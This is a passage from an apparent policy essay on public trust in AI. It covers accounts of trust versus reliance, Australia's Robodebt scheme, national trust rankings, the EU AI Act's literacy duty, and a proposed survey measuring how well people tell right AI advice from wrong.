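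Practice in judging AI answers, with the right answers revealed afterwards, therefore looks more promising than general lessons about how AI works. Teachers can provide that feedback by setting problems whose answers they already know, which employers and ordinary users often cannot do. Combining this practice with task-specific warnings would probably work best, but no randomised experiment seems to have tested the combination and counted how much right and wrong advice people followed months later.

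## Is it better for a public to trust AI more?

The argument for more trust starts with the harm distrust can do. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, point out that AI systems now diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, so people who refuse to trust them will be worse off. A randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024 measured a similar loss. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among those who could consult the language model GPT-4 and 74% among those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Distrust may not be the only reason the doctors with GPT-4 gained so little, since some probably didn't know how to put a full case to the model.

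A large part of the public can also turn down a useful tool. In September 2020 the health service in England and Wales launched a phone app, a simple automated system rather than AI, that warned people when they had been near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19. Only 28% of the population used it regularly. Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it prevented 284,000 cases in about three months by one method and 594,000 by another. They calculated that each extra percentage point of users could have cut cases by 0.8% or 2.3%, depending on the method, so ten extra points might have prevented between 8% and 20% of cases.

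Some people had no suitable phone, but others feared that the government would track whom they met. They were mistaken, because the phones exchanged random codes and kept no central list of contacts. But they had some reason to be suspicious, because the government had tested an earlier version that sent contacts to a central database, and dropped it a few months before the launch.

Some projects also cannot go ahead without public consent. England's care.data scheme, which would have pooled patients' records from family doctors for research and planning, closed in 2016 after more than a million people opted out of sharing their data.

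### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) says in *What we don't understand about trust* that having more trust is "a stupid aim". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much. O'Neill would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, which means judging whether people are competent, honest and dependable in the matter at hand. She might trust a particular schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

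For this reason O'Neill considers opinion polls a very bad guide to trust. Anyone asked whether they trust teachers could sensibly reply, "To do what?" The Melbourne survey partly avoids this problem, because most of its respondents read about a particular use of AI. But its national score averages answers about healthcare with answers about hiring, which removes the distinction O'Neill cares about.

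She also argues that an institution can't rebuild trust, because other people give it. It can only be trustworthy and provide good evidence that it is. Formal accountability often fails to provide this evidence and gets in the way of the work. A midwife told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. O'Neill prefers the example of a shop that takes back socks without questions, because the shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers. An AI company could do something similar by agreeing to pay for losses caused by its system's mistakes, and customers would learn more from that than from a promise that the system is safe.

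O'Neill's aim is hard to disagree with, but it requires people to tell trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones. Advocates of more trust have a point when people can't do this, because those people are still better off trusting more if most of the available systems are good and mistakes do little harm.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

O'Neill's examples are people and shops. Some philosophers think that nobody can trust an AI system, only rely on it. They usually start from the distinction between trusting and relying that Annette Baier drew in 1986. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) illustrates it with her example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on him.

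Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, turns this into an argument about AI by comparing three accounts of trust. On the rational account, people trust someone when they predict that he will do what they need. The affective account also requires him to act out of goodwill towards them. The normative account instead adds that he must act because he ought to, and that he deserves blame if he doesn't. AI has no goodwill and cannot take the blame, so it meets only the rational account, which Ryan considers a description of reliance rather than trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats women fairly only because he fears legal sanctions. His female staff can rely on him, but they would be unwise to trust him. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) likewise argues that AI is not a suitable object of trust if trust requires the right motives.

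In *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. She describes trust as a relationship between peers, and argues that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can establish how likely a system is to do its task and keep records that show who is to blame for a failure. A well-run hospital's software department can do both, but the hospital's patients rarely see the records.

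Bryson and Ryan worry that talk of trusting AI lets companies avoid responsibility. When people buy something on eBay, Ryan says, they rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company and its staff. If he is right, people who say in a survey that they trust AI are describing either trust in whoever builds and runs it or reliance on the AI itself. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that survey answers reflect both, since labelling a chatbot as Chinese lowered people's trust in its honesty and goodwill but not in its competence.

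Kelp and Simion reply that a machine's function sets a standard for what it should do. A satnav ought to find an accurate route, so the more reliably it does so, the more trustworthy it is for that task. They add that people ordinarily say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a run-down one, and that Ryan's side has to explain why everyone is mistaken. But a system can fulfil its function and still do harm. Critics give the example of YouTube's recommender, which might fulfil its function of keeping people watching by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, though this would not protect viewers from the harm. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations at all.

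Nguyen gives a different reply in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. Climbers who trust a rope have stopped wondering whether it will hold, and if it fails they feel something much sharper than disappointment, because they had come to treat it almost as part of themselves. People can clearly trust AI in this sense, and the Ipsos statement "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work" describes it almost exactly. But a government would hardly want more of this kind of trust for its own sake, since it is the kind shown by employees who submit AI output without reading it.

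Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) takes the middle position that the technology must work reliably and the people around it must be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that such a network could treat some groups unjustly even if every part worked and everyone meant well.

The dispute is partly about the meaning of "trust". If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, people can trust a machine, though Ryan would call that attitude reliance. He and Bryson add that good performance is not enough for the public, who also need someone to be accountable for the results.

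### What distrust is for

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why. From 2015 the government used an automated process to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The process took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight in which she truthfully reported nothing, and calculate a debt. She then had to prove that she didn't owe the money.

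By early 2017, people who had received these demands were publishing their stories on a website called Not My Debt. Legal-aid lawyers later took test cases to court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023 a royal commission described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that, before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

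The software did the calculation it was supposed to do, so it could have scored full marks on a test of system reliability. More public trust would only have led more people to pay money they didn't owe.

Some political philosophers think democracies need this sort of distrust. In *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust*, Krishnamurthy takes her account of distrust from Martin Luther King and defines it as a confident belief that others will not act justly. King did not expect white moderates to act justly if black Americans simply waited, so he organised protests. On this view, distrust is valuable because of what it leads people to do. *On the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015) replies that it may also be valuable in itself.

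Robodebt supports Krishnamurthy's argument, but it also shows that distrust achieves little without institutions to act on it. In March 2017 a member of an administrative tribunal ruled against a debt based on averaging. The government didn't appeal or change the scheme, which continued for more than two years until the court cases. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that people who distrust one thing always have to trust something else. Australians who contested their debts had to trust their own payslips, their lawyers and the courts.

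Paaßen and colleagues defend "healthy distrust", a justified wariness of how somebody uses an AI system. They also raise a good objection, that institutions might have to wait a long time for everyone to get over their distrust while the benefits of AI go to waste. They answer that the delay is worthwhile, given the record of algorithmic discrimination, data theft and surveillance. Their answer is persuasive for a system that issues debts, but much less so for an app that could have prevented thousands of infections a week.

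Distrust is also useful only if it is selective. If people objected to every automated system, their objections would not help officials identify the bad ones. Political scientist Pippa Norris's book *In Praise of Skepticism* treats cynicism and credulity as the same kind of error, because cynics underestimate how well institutions perform and credulous people overestimate it.

### Four situations and one score

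The table shows what can happen when a public has high or low trust in a system that does or doesn't deserve it.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy system** | People use it and benefit | People lose the benefit, as many did with the COVID-19 app |
| **Untrustworthy system** | People come to harm, and few of them complain | People avoid or contest it, as they did with Robodebt |

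More trust helps in the top row and does harm in the bottom row. A trust score shows roughly which column a country is in, but not which row.

Suppose each answer in a survey is a judgement about one system, and a judgement is misplaced if the person trusts a system that doesn't deserve it or distrusts one that does. If *s* per cent of answers express trust and *q* per cent of systems deserve it, then at least |*s* − *q*| per cent of the judgements are misplaced. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest scores in the Melbourne survey.

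| Systems that deserve trust | Finland (25% willing to trust) | Nigeria (79%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | at least 0% misplaced | at least 54% |
| 50% | at least 25% | at least 29% |
| 80% | at least 55% | at least 1% |

If a quarter of systems deserve trust, Finns could be right about every one. If four-fifths do, Nigerians could be right about almost all of them, but as many as 41% of their judgements could be wrong if they trusted the wrong systems. Nobody knows the true share, and it may differ between the two countries. Refusing a good system and trusting a bad one also do different amounts of harm. Refusing a good photo editor is a minor loss, but paying a false debt may be a serious one.

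Whether a system deserves trust also depends on its purpose. Baier remarked in her Tanner Lectures that members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy towards one another. Similarly, a government might use accurate and secure software to find and arrest its critics, and the public would not be better off for trusting it.

### The tool, the firm and the state

A person can reasonably trust a tool a lot and the company behind it very little. Someone might use a translation app for menus because it has always got them right, but never paste in a letter from her doctor because she doubts the company would keep it private. She might also think her government would do nothing about a leak. These judgements rest on different evidence, so a better translation model would be a reason to change only the first.

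Paaßen and colleagues give an example of distrust that no improvement to the tool would remove. A health insurer uses a program, certified by independent agencies, to estimate people's risk of illness. A customer may accept that the program is sound and still distrust the insurer, which makes more money if it overstates her risk.

Weak oversight can be a good reason to trust a firm less, because the firm has less to fear from breaking its promises, but it does not make an AI translation less accurate. So Nigerians do not contradict themselves by topping the Melbourne ranking while doubting their state's ability to regulate AI.

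Many people also have no say in whether a system affects them. Paaßen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who called a possible harm a risk if it follows from one's own decision and a danger if it comes from outside. A debt-collection program is a risk for the official who adopts it but a danger for welfare recipients. Luhmann thought that trust applies only to risks, so on his view it makes no sense to ask the recipients to trust the program. The Melbourne questions measure how willing people are to rely on AI, but the Australian government applied Robodebt to people on benefits without asking whether they were willing to rely on it.

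## Should governments aim to raise trust or literacy scores?

Canada's government treats its place in the Melbourne ranking as a problem to solve. Its *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) cites a rank of 42nd out of 47 for trust in AI and 44th for AI training and literacy. The strategy calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on the use of AI, and trust "the north star of this strategy". The government reasons that Canadians must use AI to benefit from it, and must trust AI before they will use it. Prime Minister Mark Carney made the same connection in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), promising to build trust so that all Canadians could use AI safely and with confidence.

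Some figures in the strategy cast doubt on this. About 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms have adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany and 18% in France. But in the Melbourne data, people in Germany and France trust AI slightly less than Canadians do, at 3.5 out of 7 against 3.6. Managers, who decide whether a firm adopts AI, may trust it more than the public does, but then public trust is not what holds the firms back. A small change in Canada's score could also change its rank a lot. Its average is level with those of Australia, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and a rise of 0.2 points would lift it by at least eight places.

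The strategy refers to trust, but its list of outcomes doesn't include a trust score. The government promises free AI literacy training for everyone, including a million students starting college or university, and wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034. It plans to earn trust through privacy and online safety laws. Leaving out a trust score seems wise, but the training target measures how many people the training reaches, not what they learn.

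Other governments also count learners. Britain plans, with industry, to give 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030. The best-known example is Finland's Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched in 2018 to teach 1% of Finns. The Finnish government later offered it to the rest of the EU in every official language. Yet Finland is last in the Melbourne ranking of trust and near the bottom for self-rated knowledge. The course may still be excellent, since 1% of a population is far too few to move a national average, and those who take it may learn to be more careful.

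In Britain, think tanks are among those arguing for raising trust itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* describes public attitudes as a serious problem for the government's plans, because 38% of people cite lack of trust as a barrier to adopting AI.

### What European law requires

The European Union also hopes that trust in AI will increase its use. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, trace the idea to a 2020 White Paper, in which the European Commission called lack of trust a main factor holding AI back and proposed an "ecosystem of trust". One purpose of the resulting AI Act, stated in Article 1, is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but the Act sets no target for how many Europeans should trust AI.

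The EU AI Act does impose a duty on AI literacy. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. It originally required them to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI for them. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus weakened this duty. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) reports that the new version has been in force since 27 July 2026.

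Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both versions. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, according to the Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

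The EU changed the wording because, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller firms in particular. That reasoning is fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter but less convincing for a hospital, and the new wording applies to both. The change may make little difference in practice, because the old version never defined "sufficient". But a company whose staff learn nothing from a training video now has a better claim to have complied.

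The Act's definition of AI literacy also covers "affected persons", such as someone whose benefit claim is processed by an AI system, but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them about AI.

### Four paths to trust

A government that does want to raise trust might consult the Melbourne study. Gillespie and colleagues propose four paths to trust and use a statistical model to estimate the strength of each.

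| Path | What respondents report | Link with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | That current laws make AI safe, and that organisations will use it in the public interest | 0.62 |
| Motivational | That they expect benefits from AI | 0.23 |
| Knowledge | That they understand AI, can use it and have had training | 0.11 |
| Uncertainty | That they are concerned about its risks | −0.08 |

Coefficients like these usually show how many standard deviations trust rises when one of the other answers rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same. On that reading, the institutional path is more than five times as strong as the knowledge path, which also includes the small test about common technologies. A minister might conclude that she should pass laws rather than offer courses.

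But the institutional path measures people's beliefs about laws and organisations, not the laws themselves. Those beliefs may partly reflect the same general liking for AI as the trust score. Gillespie and colleagues' warning that their data cannot establish causes applies here too, although their main text calls the four paths "drivers" and describes their "influence" on trust.

The 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024 allow a rough check of whether confidence in safeguards drives trust. If it does, the two should rise and fall together. The changes correlate at only about 0.3, and with so few countries the true correlation could easily be zero. Confidence in safeguards rose most in South Korea, from 3.4 to 4.0 out of 7, yet willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. In Japan, confidence in safeguards rose slightly, while willingness to rely on AI fell further than anywhere else.

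Gillespie and colleagues also do not recommend aiming for a higher score. They warn against treating lower trust in advanced economies as a deficit and suggest it may be "appropriate rational caution". They also write that high trust among employees is not simply an end in itself. The Canadian strategy cites their ranking as evidence of a gap without mentioning their warning.

### When a measure becomes a target

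In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Around the same time as Goodhart, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor.

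Suppose a minister has €10 million and one year to raise her country's trust score. Inspecting the AI systems in hospitals would raise it by one point, but only after three years, when patients have noticed the difference. An advertising campaign would raise it by three points before the next survey. A rise in the score was some evidence that the systems had improved before she had a target, but now it may reflect only the advertising.

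A minister could also raise the trust score by keeping failures quiet, which would do more harm. Laux and colleagues describe how Britain required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. The reports were meant to make research more trustworthy, but they seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. A minister with a trust target would have had a good reason not to publish them.

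A target for self-reported literacy would favour teaching that makes people feel knowledgeable. One text, for example, left Estonian students surer of how ChatGPT works but no better at judging its answers. A target for tested literacy is harder to meet without teaching people something, though schools may teach only what the test covers, such as how to spot misshapen hands in AI images.

### What PISA rankings did to schools

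PISA gives the best evidence of how governments respond to an international ranking. In the first round in 2000, German pupils scored 484 in reading, below the OECD average, and the gap between pupils from rich and poor homes was one of the widest. Germans still call this the "PISA shock". The country's states agreed on common standards for what pupils should know, and the federal government put €4 billion into all-day schools. By 2012 the reading score had risen to 508, with much of the gain among weaker pupils.

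It is hard to know how much of the rise came from the reforms, and the score had fallen back to 480 by 2022, after the pandemic. But the ranking drew attention to an inequality that German politicians had neglected, and most of their reforms were worth making regardless of their effect on the score.

After poor PISA results in 2010, Wales's education minister set a target of ranking among the top 20 school systems by 2015. The Welsh government published a guide to using PISA in lessons, to make pupils familiar with its style of question. In 2014, with the goal out of reach, the government switched to a target of 500 points by 2021. Wales scored 477 in reading in 2015 and 466 in 2022. A rank was a particularly poor target because it also depends on how well pupils in other countries do.

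Scores can also change because of who takes the test. In 2018 Sweden excluded about 11% of its pupils from PISA, up from under 6% in 2015 and well over the usual limit of 5%. If the extra 5% would have scored 100 points below average, leaving them out raised Sweden's average by about five points, which would account for most of the six-point rise in its reading score. Sweden's national audit office later criticised how the authorities had handled the matter, though the figures don't show that anyone set out to cheat.

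In 2014 a group of academics complained in an open letter to the OECD that PISA's three-year cycle pushed governments towards quick fixes. They had a point, but teachers who prepare pupils for PISA are at least teaching them to read and calculate, whereas a campaign for trust in AI might only improve people's opinion of it. The OECD also sets rules for who must take the test and checks whether countries follow them, but nobody does this for the trust rankings.

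### What the surveys are good for

Opinion polls are still useful to governments. An online poll of a thousand people is cheap and can help a government decide which worries to look into. The OECD identifies public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed, and links some of that resistance to earlier failures of automated decisions. It recommends clear accountability and ways for people to seek redress, which is better than trying to persuade the public that nothing will go wrong.

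Surveys are also more dependable for following one country over time than for comparing countries. Suppose that a country's published score is its true score plus a bias *b* from translation and answering habits. If the bias stays the same, it cancels out when one subtracts the first year's score from the second's:

(true score in year 2 + *b*) − (true score in year 1 + *b*) = change in true score.

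This works only if the questions, the survey panel and what people understand by "AI" stay the same, and that understanding may not have stayed the same as chatbots arrived. It also helps to look at every year, because a minister could claim success or announce a crisis by choosing the starting year. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people in Great Britain who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by five percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Ipsos, whose surveys supplied those data, reports a fall from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Both reports are correct, since they cover different periods.

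A public panel can be more useful than a poll because its members have time to learn about a particular system. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) describes one that considered Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' conversations. After discussion, 74% of members thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The foundation Nesta recommended rules for obtaining consent, a way for staff to give feedback, and monitoring of waiting times. A council thinking of buying the tool would learn more from those recommendations than from the 74% figure.

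### Trustworthy, or an acceptable risk?

If governments shouldn't aim to raise trust, they could aim to make AI trustworthy, which is roughly what Onora O'Neill recommends. They would then need a way to tell which systems are trustworthy. Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act wrongly treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable.

Laux and colleagues note that the proposal banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". They argue that deciding what is acceptable is a value judgement, such as how many wrongly refused loans to accept in exchange for faster decisions. In their account, the proposal left most of these judgements to developers, who could often assess their own systems before selling them, while loan applicants had no defined role. The researchers also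 argue that maintaining trustworthiness takes continuing checks, communication and accountability, so a single assessment before sale cannot establish it.

The public may also disagree with the experts. People who have suffered discrimination, for example, can reasonably distrust a certificate that satisfies everyone else. If people judge AI's risks by how much they trust the regulator, the Act can create trust in AI only if the public already trusts the regulator.

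*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favourable account. Few people can examine an AI system themselves, so the Act has providers manage the risks and certify high-risk systems with the CE mark, while regulators oversee the process. People already rely on this mark when they buy a kettle without inspecting its wiring.

The comparison with a kettle suits some AI systems better than others. Almost everyone agrees that a kettle should not give its owner an electric shock, but people disagree about which families a council should investigate. Laux and colleagues are therefore most persuasive about AI in public services, which was their subject. The final Act meets part of their criticism by requiring providers to monitor systems after sale and letting people complain to the authorities, but it still leaves many of the first judgements of risk to companies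 that profit from a favourable result.

### Other things to aim at

The table compares possible targets. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has used most of these measures as national targets for AI.

| Target | Cost | Comparability between countries | Easiest way to manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | Low | Poor | Advertise, or keep failures quiet |
| Self-reported literacy | Low | Poor | Run courses that build confidence |
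| Audited system performance | High | Good for the same task and language | Tune the system to the audit |
| Rate of serious incidents | Moderate | Poor until reporting is equally good | Don't report them |
| Access to redress | Moderate | Fair for similar decisions | Settle the easy complaints first |
| Tested literacy | High | Fair | Teach to the test |
| Calibration | High | Unproven | Coach people on known tasks |

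Performance audits measure a system's reliability directly. But the AI Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider chooses. By that definition even Robodebt performed well, so auditors would also have to check whether a system's purpose is lawful. They should keep their test cases secret, or developers will tune systems to pass them.

Incident rates have the opposite weakness, because countries that report honestly look worse. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to, for example, a death, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. If one country has 100 such incidents and reports 90, and another has 300 and reports 60, the second will appear safer. A government could also lower its figure by making incidents harder to report, for example with a longer form. Early on, a rise in reported incidents may well mean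 that reporting has improved.

Access to redress is the most neglected of these targets and probably the hardest to fake, provided that auditors don't rely on complaints alone. They could recheck a random sample of 1,000 automated decisions. If 50 were wrong and the agency had already corrected ten of those after a complaint, people would have received redress in 20% of the cases where they deserved it. Better software would reduce the number of errors and a better complaints process would raise the share corrected, but an advertising campaign would change neither figure.

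Governments could also write such measures into contracts. The Policymaker's *Is trust the missing lever in Australia's AI policy?* proposes that suppliers show evidence of risk assessment and human oversight before a public body approves their system, and that agencies then monitor its performance. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* already scores central governments on matters such as oversight bodies and the transparency of their algorithms. The scores come from a survey of the governments themselves, and a government can report having an ethics board even if that board has never stopped a project.

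PISA 2029 will be the first large international test of AI literacy, but it will cover only 15-year-olds. Human-automation researchers have cared most about calibration, or how closely people's trust in a system matches its reliability, but no country seems to have measured it in a national sample.

### How a calibration survey could work

Researchers would draw 2,000 adults at random from a population register or a list of addresses, and interviewers would bring a tablet to people who are not online. Each person would do 24 everyday tasks from a pool of 120, such as checking whether a tenancy agreement allows a rent increase or working out a dose from a medicine leaflet. For each task, they would answer alone, see an AI's answer and explanation, and then give a final answer. They would receive a small payment for each correct final answer.

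The researchers would use recorded answers from real AI models, selected so that each person saw 14 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Each task would have to contain enough evidence for a careful person to notice a mistake. The researchers could test this with a pilot group given plenty of time.

The score would be *h* − *f*, where *h* is how often people accept the AI's corrections and *f* is how often they give up a right answer for its wrong one. Someone who always follows the AI and someone who never does would both score zero, because neither distinguishes good advice from bad.

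The table shows three imaginary countries, and how a campaign that makes people more trusting but no more discerning would affect the third. The last two columns show how many more correct answers people would get per 100 questions by using AI, assuming that they would be right 60% of the time alone and that the AI's mistakes are independent of theirs.

| | *h* | *f* | Score | Gain if the AI is right 80% of the time | Gain if it is right 50% of the time |
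|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 95% | 60% | 35 | 23.2 | 1.0 |
| Country B | 60% | 20% | 40 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| Country C | 60% | 50% | 10 | 13.2 | −3.0 |
| Country C after the campaign | 80% | 70% | 10 | 17.2 | −5.0 |

The campaign would raise country C's place in a trust ranking but leave its calibration score at 10. People would get four more correct answers with the good system and two fewer with the poor one.

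B is better than A at telling good advice from bad, but A gains more from an AI that is usually right because B rejects too much good advice. The score doesn't reflect this because it weights rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice equally, though the two errors are rarely equally serious. Researchers should therefore publish *h* and *f* separately, along with the gains for systems of different accuracy.

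The score would be precise enough. On these assumptions, the survey would record more than 11,000 cases where the AI could correct somebody and 12,000 where it could mislead somebody. After allowing for weighting and for the similarity between one person's answers, the margin of error would be two or three points. The cost would be harder to justify, because long interviews with a random sample would probably come to several hundred thousand euros per country, perhaps ten times as much as an online poll.

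### Would the results mean anything?

An AI that is wrong in ten cases out of 24 is much worse than the ones people now use, and respondents would soon become suspicious. But with a realistic error rate, each person would see only one or two mistakes, too few to judge how well that person catches them. The survey could give a second random group advice that is wrong about as often as a current chatbot's, and report results only for that group as a whole. This group would probably catch a smaller share of the mistakes, since people tend to stop checking a system that rarely fails. If so, the main survey would overstate how carefully the public checks AI advice.

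The score would also partly measure general knowledge. A nurse will notice a wrong dose because she knows the right one, whatever she thinks of AI. It helps to record each person's answer before showing them the AI's, because researchers can then compare people who did equally well alone. Comparisons between countries would still have this problem, because a tenancy agreement may be familiar in one country and strange in another. The researchers would need to translate the tasks carefully and test whether each one works the same way everywhere. They would do better not to publish a ranking for the first round or two.

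Models also change quickly, so the researchers would have to replace some of the recorded answers in every round. They would have to keep others to tell whether scores changed because people did or because the AI's mistakes did. The tasks they kept would have to stay secret, because a government with a calibration target could coach people on any it knew about. Coaching would do less damage here than with a trust score, since practice at catching an AI's mistakes is useful even if the motive is a better result. But people coached to catch invented references might still miss a wrong sum.

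The survey might be most useful within a single country. A government that plans to train millions of people could first offer the course to a random half of a sample, then give both halves the tasks six months later. If *h* and *f* both rose, the course would have taught people to trust AI more, and if both fell, to be wary of it. Only a wider gap between the two would show that people had learned when to rely on AI. Governments now count how many people complete such courses, which cannot distinguish these results.

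A calibration survey would still miss systems that people don't choose to use, such as Robodebt. People who are good at judging AI output still can't cancel a false debt themselves, so a government would also need to measure access to redress.
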